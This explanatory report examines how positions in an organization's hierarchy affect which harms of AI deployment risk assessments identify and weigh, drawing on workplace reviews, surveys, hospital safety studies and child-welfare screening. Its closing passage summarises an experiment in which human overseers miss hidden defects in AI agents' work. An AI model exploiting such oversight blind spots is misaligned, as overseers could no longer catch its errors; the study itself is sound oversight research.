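# How an organization's hierarchy shapes which harms of AI deployment get noticed and weighted

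## What happens in an AI risk assessment, and who carries it out?

In an AI risk assessment, an organization works out what could go wrong if it uses an AI system, how bad that would be, and what to do about it. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers carry out these assessments, sometimes because a law requires it and sometimes under their own rules. The organization using the system (the deployer) needs its own assessment because the company that built the system (the developer) is usually a separate organization and has limited knowledge of how any one customer will use its product.

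An assessment can only include what its writers know or think to ask about. A director, a supervisor, a caseworker and an applicant know different things about the same system, so the result depends partly on which of them the deployer asks.

### From description to decision

Methods vary, but most follow roughly the same steps. In a hypothetical case, a county benefits office plans to use an AI system that sorts applications for assistance and recommends which ones to deny.

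The office first records what the system will do, which data it will use, how often staff will run it, who makes the final decision on a denial and which groups of applicants it will affect. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a similar description from public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems. They must also set out the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and the measures to take if a risk materialises.

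Next the office lists possible harms, or risks. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) defines a harm as a negative impact that has actually occurred and a risk as the possibility that a harm will occur under certain conditions. The office enters the risks in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk and columns for its scores, its remedy and its owner, the person responsible for dealing with it.

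Someone then scores each row for severity and likelihood. A common rule is to rate both from 1 to 5 and multiply them, giving scores from 1 to 25. A Kenyan lawyer described this rule in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026), an interview study of 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries. Other interviewees prefer ratings of low, medium and high, or ask what the worst case would be.

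Both numbers in the product are judgments. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that assessors choose a likelihood level using the available evidence, expert judgment and professional experience, rather than defining likelihood in the statistical sense. Severity ratings also depend on who makes them. Vei and colleagues point to research on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, whose curators often rate the same incident differently. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes a particular trade-off between them, so a trivial harm that is almost certain (1 × 5) gets the same score as a catastrophe that is very unlikely (5 × 1).

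Finally, the office chooses remedies and decides whether to go ahead. One French consultant in the study by Wairimu and colleagues asks clients which recommended measures are already in place, which are realistic and which they cannot afford. At a Brazilian participant's organization, when staff cannot reduce a high risk in time, they escalate it to senior leaders, who formally accept it. Another organization sometimes lets projects proceed before remedies are finished and documents the risk in the meantime. A harm ranked high on the register therefore has a good chance of getting money and attention, while a low-ranked one may simply be accepted and one missing from the register is never considered in these decisions.

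### Naming a harm and weighing it

Identification and valuation are separate steps in an AI risk assessment. In identification, someone names a possible harm and enters it in the assessment. In valuation, someone gives a named harm a severity, a likelihood or a weight against other concerns. An underrated harm is easier to catch than an omitted one, because it is still listed, so a colleague can dispute its rating.

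Interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) suggest that people who build or use AI systems can miss major harms. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency held 38 interviews with developers, deployers and experts in five areas, including public benefits. Of the eight respondents who build or use systems for public benefits, five brought up bias without prompting, and five brought up privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, although one of the systems supports decisions on social insurance applications. Only one developer mentioned loss of income, though the most direct harm a benefits system can do to an applicant is to help take the benefit away. The group is small, and some respondents may have had wrongful refusals in mind when they spoke of bias.

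FRA found the same pattern in the other areas. For example, no respondent in education mentioned the right to education. Many of the assessments were also informal. One deployer of a search tool for asylum cases said it was an "unspoken premise" that the tool did not compromise the right to asylum.

### Who fills in the form, and from what

The most detailed recent account of practice is the study by Wairimu and colleagues of privacy impact assessments, which examine how a use of personal data could harm people. These overlap heavily with AI assessments. FRA found that current assessments of AI systems concentrate on data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks, and under the AI Act a deployer may rely on a data protection assessment it has already done. The study is limited to professionals whom the researchers reached through their own networks and by referral, so it records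 how specialists describe the work.

Several practitioners described the assessment as the work of one person. A privacy engineer in the United States rarely sees teams complete one together. Instead, one business person gets the job and asks other teams for particular facts. According to a Swedish specialist, that person often lacks the necessary knowledge, so the data protection officer, who advises the organization on privacy law, has to support or even lead the work. In one case in Estonia there was no such officer, and the task went to someone who seemed to understand it. But a British adviser described a shared process in which the project team begins the assessment and the privacy office reviews it.

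Before listing harms, half of the participants run a short screening to see whether a full assessment is necessary. Two of them warned that an assessor who does not understand the process can answer the screening questions wrongly, find little or no risk, and so never do the full assessment.

In a full assessment, assessors most often find risks by drawing on what they already know. Of the 22 participants who explained how they identify risks, 11 named brainstorming, discussion or professional experience. Fewer work from prompts: seven look for harms to the individuals concerned, five go through legal principles or protection goals, and five use published lists and similar resources. Experience helps if it is relevant to the risk. A privacy officer will readily think of a data leak, but perhaps not of problems at the benefits counter.

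The people whose data are at stake are seldom consulted. Twenty-one participants discussed involving them, and 11 said it happens rarely, if ever. They explained that clients saw no reason for it, that it costs money, that the product was confidential, or, as one adviser put it, that consultation is not mandatory for every project. Five do involve them, for example through surveys and focus groups. Six consult the employee council as their representative, which makes sense if the system processes staff data, but the assessor learns little about customers or claimants this way.

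Vendors are the other main source. Large vendors supply ready-made assessments of their products, which clients use to write their own, though one American consultant called vendors' documents intentionally vague. Local governments in the United States depend on vendors in much the same way. Johnson and Dotan (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven cities and found that purchasing rules, some decades old, shape which AI a city buys and who has the power to make decisions about it.

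*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, puts to vendors. The researchers read 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people. They found that governments want the sheets for due diligence and risk assessment, while vendors often treat them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lack the detail on design, testing and governance that a buyer would need. The ten public employees they interviewed worked in jobs such as IT, privacy, procurement, finance and innovation, and none was a caseworker. This gives an idea of which employees handle the information, but the sample doesn't represent local government as a whole, because the researchers sought out people who handle the sheets or evaluate and oversee AI systems.

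Even an honest vendor could not fill in the whole risk register. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates first-order effects, such as whether a system's outputs are accurate, from second-order effects, the consequences of people using it in real life. A vendor can test how often its system wrongly recommends a denial, but no test on stored applications will show how many people abandon a claim because nobody answers the phone.

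An AI risk assessment can cover many questions and still draw on few points of view. The audit method in *Impact Matters!* (2026) has 218 questions on 68 topics, which auditors put to an organizational lead and a technical lead in the core interviews. Beyond these, they interview users or affected people only if the case seems to need it.

### Four positions

A person's position is their place in or outside the organization, and four positions are enough to describe most deployers. An executive, such as the director of the benefits office, decides whether to adopt the system and answers for the whole organization. A middle manager, such as a supervisor of caseworkers, runs a unit and reports upward. A frontline worker, such as a caseworker, uses the system or deals directly with the people it affects. An affected person, such as an applicant for benefits, is outside the organization, and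 the system makes or informs decisions about them.

Specialists such as privacy officers, IT managers and buyers tend to fill in the risk assessment form. They count as executives or middle managers, depending on their rank. Most of them don't use the system on real cases or meet the applicants.

Published guidance favours consulting more widely. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents and found that anticipating risks better was among the main reasons given for involving affected communities. But when they surveyed 130 AI practitioners and held ten follow-up interviews, they found that commercial priorities such as customer value and compliance mostly determine whom companies involve. Those practitioners work on the developers' side, so the deployer cannot assume the developer has consulted the applicants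 either.

### One register, two assessors

Suppose the county office asks the director and a caseworker to fill in the register separately. The figures below are invented.

The director lists two harms and scores each by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. Wrong denials would be serious but unlikely (4 × 2 = 8). A data breach would be worse and about as unlikely (5 × 2 = 10), so it ranks first on the director's form.

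The caseworker lists both harms and gives them the same severity as the director did, but different likelihoods. Wrong denials score 4 × 4 = 16 and the breach scores 5 × 1 = 5. The caseworker also adds two harms. Some applicants will give up because they cannot reach a person (4 × 4 = 16), and staff will spend unpaid time correcting the system (3 × 5 = 15).

The office has to merge the two forms and decides to average the scores. The director left two rows blank, so the office also needs a rule for blanks.

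| Possible harm | Director | Caseworker | Average, blank counts as 0 | Average, blank ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 8 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Data breach | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Applicants give up | blank | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Unpaid correction time | blank | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |

If the office counts blanks as zero, wrong denials rank first with 12 and giving up ranks second with 8. If it ignores blanks, giving up ranks first with 16, unpaid time second with 15, and wrong denials third. If the office pays for remedies only where the score is 10 or more, it would fix one problem when blanks count as zero and three when they are ignored. If it had asked only the director, it would have spent its money on the breach.

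The assessors' positions in the organization affected the assessment in two ways. Both assessors saw the harm of wrong denials but disagreed about how likely it was. Only one of them listed the harm of people giving up, and the effect of that omission depended on how the form calculated its result.

Counting a blank as zero is harsher than any score the director could have given, since the lowest possible score is 1 × 1 = 1. The effect grows with the number of people asked. If nine managers leave the row blank and one caseworker scores it 16, the average is 1.6. Ignoring blanks lets a single assessor's worry, which may be mistaken, into the ranking at full strength. Both rules have problems because a blank doesn't show whether the director considered the risk that applicants would give up and dismissed it, or never thought of it.

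The office can find out by asking the director to score the two new rows on the merged list. If the director rates giving up at 4 × 2 = 8, its average becomes 12, the same as wrong denials.

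## Do people at different levels of an organization see different harms?

In the invented county office, the director and the caseworker disagreed about how likely one harm was, and the caseworker listed two harms that the director did not. Research on real workplaces shows that senior employees write more about technology and strategy when they discuss AI, while junior employees complain more about what it does to their careers and their relations with colleagues. It is much less certain that they would list different harms for the same system, because researchers have rarely asked them to.

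### Workplace reviews

The largest body of evidence comes from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously review their employers. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, analysed more than 12 million reviews of US firms from 2008 to 2026. They searched the reviews since 2021 for 34 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "copilot" and "algorithm". Reviewers enter pros and cons in separate fields, so the researchers could see whether a person mentioned AI as a benefit or a drawback.

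Reviewers usually give a job title but not a rank. Keum and Wang therefore estimated rank with a model from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The model uses a person's title, employer, industry and career history to place them in one of seven levels, from entry level (such as an accounting intern) through manager to senior executive (such as a CEO).

Comparing ranks across firms would be misleading, since a software firm may have both more senior staff and more AI than a restaurant chain. Keum and Wang's strictest analysis therefore compares only employees in the same firm, year and occupation, such as a junior and a senior accountant at one bank in 2025. In that analysis, each step up the seven levels is associated with 0.5 to 2.6 more mentions of AI per 1,000 reviews, depending on the years covered. The average since 2021 was 2.3 mentions per 1,000 reviews, but mentions have risen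 steeply, and the highest estimate comes from 2025 and 2026.

Senior employees are more likely than juniors to praise AI in their reviews, and somewhat more likely to list it as a drawback. When Keum and Wang compared people within the same firm and year, each step up in seniority was associated with 0.41 more mentions of AI per 1,000 reviews under "pros" and 0.17 more under "cons". Most people at every rank don't mention AI. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of reviews did.

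Keum and Wang took the few thousand reviews that mention AI and used a language model to score how likely each sentence was to concern each of twelve workplace topics. The table gives the change in that score, in percentage points, for each step up the hierarchy. A plus sign means senior people raise the topic more, and a minus sign means junior people do. A dash means Keum and Wang report no clear difference, and an asterisk marks a difference that passes only a loose statistical test (the 10% level).

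| Topic of sentences about AI | Under "pros" | Under "cons" |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | +0.83 | +1.25 |
| Business strategy | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| Productivity | – | +0.22* |
| Ethics and corporate responsibility | +0.17 | – |
| Career and employment | – | −1.12 |
| Relations with colleagues | −0.09* | −0.31 |
| Workplace culture | −0.50* | – |
| Skill development | −0.27* | – |

With twelve topics and two fields there are 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three differences at the 10% level, so the four differences with an asterisk are weak evidence. Two of them, on skills and culture, also appear under "pros", so junior reviewers were describing benefits, such as a chance to learn. The remaining finding is that juniors' complaints about AI are more often about careers and colleagues. The career difference is also modest, since the topic's average score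 under "cons" is 16.9% and falls by about 1.1 points with each step up in seniority.

The complaints within a topic also don't always name a harm of AI. In one published example under strategy, a reviewer wrote that "not releasing chatbot earlier was a big mistake", which is a complaint about too little AI. Another reviewer, under careers, objected to "Blind pursuit of AI and continued layoffs", which does name a harm. Since people write these reviews for job seekers, they have little reason to mention harm to customers or benefit applicants. Only one of the twelve topics, ethics and corporate responsibility, obviously covers such harm.

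Star ratings follow a similar pattern. Employees who mention AI rate their workplace lower on leadership, career opportunities, pay, work-life balance and culture than those who don't. The gap shrinks with each step up and disappears at around director level, the fifth of seven seniority levels.

One reason to be careful with these results is that reviewers choose to write. Keum and Wang found that the mix of ranks among reviewers stayed stable as AI spread, and that the mix of occupations resembles official employment records. This is reassuring about who writes reviews, but it doesn't show that a worried clerk and a worried director are equally likely to bring up AI. One of their checks suggests that people's circumstances affect what they write. Among former employees, higher rank goes with a larger increase in mentions of AI under "cons" (0.27) than under "pros" (0.18), the reverse of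 the overall pattern. Senior people who have left may feel freer to criticise, or some may blame AI for the loss of their job.

Rank is also a rough estimate. Keum and Wang built a second measure from LinkedIn career histories, and it correlates with the first at only about 0.6, although the main result holds with either. The examples of manager-level titles include "account manager", a job that often involves managing clients rather than staff. The word search is imperfect too, since "AI" seems to be the employer's initials in one published example.

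The results on topics compare people within firms but not within occupations. A strategy director will write about strategy whatever the technology, so some of the difference may come from the job rather than the perspective that seniority gives.

### Surveys of executives and employees

Most surveys on AI at work cover how people feel about it. The best-known figures come from Lovich, Meier and Taylor, who surveyed 1,400 US employees for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. 76% of executives said their employees were enthusiastic about adopting AI, but only 31% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) said they were.

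The executives described their employees, while the individual contributors described themselves, so the gap shows how badly executives misread their staff. It doesn't show how the executives themselves feel about AI or which harms either group would name.

Gartner (2025) found that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work, about twice the BCG figure. Workday's *How Do Employees Feel About AI at Work* found that managers underestimated employees' enthusiasm. In that survey, 31% of the managers who make decisions about HR technology thought employees were excited about AI, while a large majority of employees were optimistic. These numbers clearly depend a lot on sample and wording, and executives can misjudge their staff in either direction.

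According to Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team's attitude for AI*, the BCG survey also found that 80% of executives believe employees' views shape decisions about AI, while 27% of individual contributors agree. An executive who thinks employees already have a say has less reason to ask them what could go wrong.

Solis (2026) cites a report by Section, an AI training company, in which 68% of individual contributors said they were anxious about AI, compared with 26% of top executives. Mood therefore differs by rank, but someone may be anxious about losing a job, about wrong decisions that hurt customers, or just about having to learn a new tool. An organization could add these worries to a risk register only if people said what they were.

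Experience may explain part of the gap. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a panel of more than 30,000 US employees whom the polling company Gallup has surveyed repeatedly since 2023. By early 2026, the percentage who used AI at least several times a week was in the low 40s among senior leaders and in the low 20s among individual contributors. Leaders are therefore more likely to know AI as a tool they use themselves. That experience is useful, but it is a poor guide to a system that schedules other people's shifts or sorts their applications.

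Using AI more doesn't necessarily make people less worried, either. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users are more than twice as likely as people who use AI a few times a month or a year to fear that their job will disappear within five years. If this held equally at every rank, senior leaders would worry more than their staff. Makridis doesn't break the fear down by rank, so the Gallup results don't show whether they do.

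Executives do anticipate some job losses. *Business leaders and employees are not on the same page about AI* (2026) reports that almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, surveyed for the economics paper *Firm Data on AI*, forecast a smaller workforce. But they may see this as a saving and leave it off a list of harms.

### One harm, several positions

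The closest thing to a survey comparing how people in different positions see a specific harm comes from schools. In a 2025 RAND survey, 61% of parents, 55% of high school students and 48% of middle school students believed that more use of AI could harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of school district leaders (eSchool News, *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace*, 2026). District leaders are the executives here, and students are the people the harm would affect.

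Teachers, the frontline workers, seem closer to the parents than to the leaders. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 70% of teachers worried that AI weakens critical thinking and research skills (Education Week, 2025). In the spring of 2026, 54% of teachers told NPR and Ipsos that AI was making it harder for their students to learn critical thinking (Lombardo, 2026). The three surveys used different words ("could harm", "worry", "making it harder"), so only the large gap between the leaders and everyone else deserves much weight.

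District leaders may have thought less about what AI does to students because they saw it as a tool for staff. In interviews for *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), leaders said they focused more on getting teachers to use AI than on rules for students, mainly because they thought it could make teachers' jobs easier. In the RAND survey, half of the students also worried about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat, a harm that teachers and leaders don't risk.

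Still, RAND named the harm in its question, so the answers show who agrees that the harm is possible, which is part of weighing it, but not who would have thought of it unprompted. A district leader who disagreed may never have considered the problem, or may have studied it closely and found the fear exaggerated. The survey also covers students' use of AI in general, much of which the schools did not introduce.

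The figures also go out of date quickly. By December 2025, 67% of students agreed that more AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps schools urged to clarify rules* (2026). District leaders' views may have changed too.

### What managers and workers describe

Interviews are better at showing what the differences are. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they used in their jobs. Each interview took about 90 minutes, and participants also demonstrated how they worked with the system.

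Five of the 16 used systems that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or made recommendations on decisions such as hiring. They could follow the AI without explaining themselves, but had to justify departing from it. Even a recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This could hide harms from managers. Colleagues hear a recruiter's reasons for overriding a bad recommendation, but if the recruiter follows it, nothing marks the case as doubtful. A manager who sees few overrides may then conclude that the system works well.

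People also saw different problems in the same kind of system. A crew member at a multinational chain noticed that the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar, and wondered whether it was ranking staff by speed. Only someone who works those shifts week after week would notice this pattern. The crew member also missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the system had replaced. A supply chain analyst was frustrated with workers who ignored the system, because "it breaks everything for everyone else". A register should probably have separate rows for unfair treatment and disruption.

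The bank employees in the study, who had to explain an automated system's loan decisions, saw harm to customers. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom was approved, and could not tell them why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical insurance problems or natural disasters, circumstances the system gave the managers little opportunity to record. A director could list "wrong denials" as a harm without knowing any of this, and would then have little idea which applicants to protect.

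Lee and colleagues did not interview any customers or the executives who chose the systems, so their study shows what frontline workers and some managers notice, but not what executives miss. The contrast between levels also depends on interviews with a handful of people.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, brought together 13 managers and 10 workers in six two-hour workshops. Participants wrote short stories about a future in which managers have AI "clones", agents that imitate a manager's voice, style and decisions and can attend meetings or answer staff in the manager's place. They then discussed the stories and the risks they saw.

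Managers and workers both worried about blame. Managers imagined having to answer for things their AI clone had said, and workers expected to be blamed if they followed a clone's advice and it went wrong. Their other fears differed. Managers feared losing their authority and professional identity, and one wondered what purpose her position would serve if an agent could do the work. Workers feared losing contact with their boss. One pointed out that employees use weekly updates and casual chats to make a good impression, which matters for promotion.

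They disagreed most plainly about induction sessions for new employees. A company vice-president thought a clone could take these over completely because they were repetitive and "a waste of time". A worker with one to two years' experience said this was exactly when she would want a real person, because newcomers have so much to sort out. The vice-president would probably list this use of the clone as a benefit and see no harm in it.

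But participants could also see harms to the other group. One manager wrote a story about a boss who no longer remembers the names and faces of new staff, and a worker estimated that an agent could replace 80% of a project manager's work. Because the workshops mixed managers and workers, nobody can tell whether the manager would have thought of this harm without workers in the room. The sample was also small and fairly young, and most participants had never used the technology they were discussing.

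Top executives appear less often in this research. INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026) includes interviews with top executives of leading companies in Hungary, who were most interested in organizational use of AI, data management, governance, business applications and effects on customers. Their interest in customers suggests that executives don't think only about the firm, but this was a pilot study and the executives were not asked about harms.

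Who notices a harm may also depend on whether it mainly affects the organization or its workers, which varies with how the organization uses AI. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classifies the workplace risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). When agents take over tasks, the risks are mainly to the organization, such as operational failures and financial losses. When agents assist people, the risks are mainly to workers, such as fading skills and psychological or social harm. Operational failures and losses tend to appear in reports to management, but fading skills usually don't, so executives are probably more likely to miss the main risks of an AI assistant for staff than those of full automation.

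### How much of this measures identification?

Very little of the research measures whether people at different levels of an organization notice different harms. None of these studies took the direct approach of asking people at several levels of one organization to list the harms of the same AI system, without suggesting any, and then comparing the lists.

Three studies each provide part of what is needed to compare the harms that people at different levels see. Keum and Wang have unprompted comments from every rank in the same firms, but they sorted the comments by topic and did not count harms. RAND asked several groups about one specific harm, but it chose that harm rather than letting respondents name their own. Hu and colleagues let managers and workers name risks freely, but their study had only 23 participants, who discussed an imagined system in mixed groups.

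The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recorded which rights its respondents brought up without prompting, but it did not compare ranks. A deployer could use the same method to compare its director, supervisors, caseworkers and some applicants, recording what each person brings up before showing any of them a list.

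## Whose view of risk is more accurate?

Finding out whether the county office's director or its caseworker has the more accurate view of wrong denials requires checking what happened to the applicants. Researchers have rarely done this for AI systems. The best studies compare employees' views of safety with recorded injuries and complications, but most were done in hospitals and did not involve AI. Frontline workers' views usually match the outcomes better than managers' views do, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

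### Hospital staff and harm to patients

For *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (2008), Singer, Falwell and colleagues surveyed staff in 92 hospitals about safety climate, the shared perception of how much an organization values safety. They invited all senior managers and physicians and a tenth of the other staff, and 18,361 people (52%) replied. They counted an answer as "problematic" if it pointed to a poor safety climate.

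In the researchers' models, frontline staff gave 4.8 percentage points more problematic answers than senior managers did, and supervisors gave 3.1 points more than senior managers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which helped fund the study, reports in *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level* that, before adjustment, 17.6% of frontline staff's answers and 12.4% of senior managers' answers were problematic.

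The size of the gap depended on the question. Among frontline staff, 33.8% feared blame or punishment for a mistake, compared with 18.8% of senior managers. But people at every level were about equally likely to have come across unsafe care, at around 30%. Senior managers have less reason to fear punishment, so they may have answered honestly about themselves and still given a poor picture of the wards.

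The gap also varied by profession. Among nurses, 19.1% of frontline workers' answers were problematic, compared with 11.5% of senior managers' answers. Among physicians, the figures were 17.0% and 16.1%. The researchers suggest this is because most physicians keep treating patients after they become managers, while other managers usually stop working at the bedside.

A follow-up study, *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009), compared the answers from 91 hospitals with complications in Medicare patients' records for 2005, such as bed sores, bleeding after surgery and infections (AHRQ, *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events*). Patients had a lower risk of complications where frontline staff rated the safety climate better, but senior managers' ratings did not predict the risk.

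Frontline staff may have given their hospital a lower rating because they had already seen many bed sores there. That would make it harder to tell whether a better climate prevents bed sores. It matters less in a risk assessment, because the staff still knew something about the harm that the senior managers' answers did not reflect.

### Injuries to hospital workers

Boden, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Who do you ask?*, studied injuries to the staff themselves. In 2012 they surveyed nurses and other patient-care workers in two large Boston hospitals, and the nurse managers who ran their units. They then checked which workers had a recorded injury in the next 12 months. Their analysis covers 1,492 workers and 72 managers.

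The order of events makes this study more convincing than many others. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, for example, reports that Tanzanian workers who gave safety lower scores were more likely to have been injured in the year before the survey, but getting hurt may have lowered their scores.

Workers and managers in Boston rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements were about ergonomic practices, four about general safety practices and one about safety leadership. Managers gave higher scores than workers on all three topics.

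| Scale | Workers' average score | Managers' average score | Odds ratio for workers' scores | Odds ratio for managers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergonomic practices | 3.13 | 3.36 | 0.73* | 0.98 |
| Safety practices | 3.74 | 4.17 | 0.60* | 0.76 |
| Safety leadership | 3.93 | 4.26 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (the 5% level).

The odds of injury are the number of people who get hurt divided by the number who don't. If 10 nurses in 100 get hurt, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio is what the odds are multiplied by when the score goes up by one point. With the ratio of 0.60 for workers' views of safety practices, a score one point higher would go with odds of 0.067 instead of 0.11, or about 6 nurses hurt in 100 instead of 10. A ratio of 1 would mean the score has no relationship with injuries.

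Boden and colleagues also found that adding the workers' scores to the managers' improved predictions on the first two scales, but adding the managers' scores to the workers' did not improve them on any scale.

The managers may still have known something about the risks. Their odds ratio for safety practices, 0.76, is in the same direction as the workers', but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with a stronger relationship than the workers' and with none at all. With only 72 managers, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

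The managers also had the harder task. The researchers matched each worker's answers with that worker's own injuries, while one manager's answers had to stand for about 20 people. A nurse who lifts heavier patients than her colleagues can account for this in her answers, but her manager gives one score for the whole unit. Deployers still have good reason to ask workers, because many individual answers can show differences that a single answer hides.

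### Evidence from other workplaces

Results from other industries are mixed. Boden and colleagues cite a study of US restaurants in which employees' views of safety predicted injuries and supervisors' views did not. But in *Perceptions of safety climate across construction personnel* (2019), Marín, Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed 266 workers, 55 supervisors and 32 site managers at 26 Colombian construction companies, and found no significant relationship between any group's safety climate scores and the company's injury rate. Companies with a wide gap between workers' and managers' scores did have more injuries.

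Several hospital studies also suggest that a wide gap between managers' and staff's views of safety is a bad sign. In the survey by Singer and colleagues, the hospitals where senior managers and frontline staff disagreed most tended to have the worst safety climates. PSNet's *How differences between manager and clinician perceptions of safety culture* summarises a study in which hospitals where the two groups' views were closer provided better care for heart attacks and other conditions. A deployer that finds a large gap between its director's and its caseworkers' views should therefore investigate, even if it cannot yet tell who is right.

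An earlier study of 25 Colombian construction companies fits less well with the idea that workers have the more accurate view of risk. *Associations between safety climate and safety management practices in the construction industry* (Marín et al., 2017) found no relationship between workers' views of the safety climate and injury rates, but companies whose safety officers reported more safety practices had fewer injuries.

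The type of question may explain this. The officers reported what their company did, which was part of their job, while the workers judged how much it cared about safety. In the county benefits office, the director may well be the best person to ask whether a second employee is supposed to review each denial, but a caseworker is more likely to know whether that review happens on a busy day.

### An algorithm for child-welfare calls

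For AI, the best-known evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and recorded community input on the project. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, this model gives the family a risk score from 1 to 20. Call screeners and their supervisors then decide whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator.

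*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analyses decisions from 2016 to 2018, so its results describe an early tool. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others, it would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who saw the scores but could overrule them, screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

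The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Who decides | Gap in the original data | Gap in the corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the algorithm | 9.0 | 7.1 |
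| Workers before the county had the algorithm | 11.3 | 7.8 |

In the corrected data, the workers' gap was still less than half of the algorithm's, so the main finding held. But the workers' gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced. The workers kept the algorithm from widening the existing gap but did little to narrow it.

A smaller gap also doesn't show that the workers judged risk more accurately. If children in one group are in danger more often, an accurate screener would investigate that group more. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured accuracy, counting a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. In the original data the algorithm did better, with 51.0% of its decisions correct against 46.5% of the workers'. In the corrected data the workers did better, with 50.4% against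 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

The workers were not trying to predict foster care. The GroupLens research group's article about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. In the worker's view, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The county would have to decide which outcome counts before it could find out whether the worker or the algorithm is right.

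Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the algorithm alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions from 2010 to 2020, before and after the tool's introduction, and found that it reduced the racial gap in screening by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in the result. Still, the workers and the algorithm may well have corrected some of each other's errors.

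A randomized trial in another county supports this. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, let teams of child-welfare workers consult a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 reports. Children whose reports were reviewed with the score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. The teams' notes suggest that the score left them more time to discuss matters it didn't cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, although they could not test this directly.

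A technical fault in Allegheny County provides more direct evidence that frontline workers can catch errors. From August 2016 to December 2017, the tool showed wrong scores for some families. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research finding that screeners were less likely to follow the tool in these cases. They could not see the correct score, so they presumably noticed that the number didn't fit the rest of the file. But the fault lasted more than a year, which shows that workers can resist an error case by case without anyone finding its cause.

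### Can frontline workers catch the errors of newer AI systems?

A screener can compare a risk score with a family's file, but an AI system that writes the file or carries out the task itself is harder to check.

Many clinicians now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Frontline workers are clearly useful for catching such errors, but the review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to realise that something is missing. A clinician can probably correct a wrong dose in the draft but may not remember an allergy that the software left out.

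*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants often felt very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct their confidence. Visible failures helped only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are too small to show how fast attention fades. But a caseworker who says "I would notice if it went wrong" may be mistaken, and their estimate of the AI's error rate can only include the errors they noticed.

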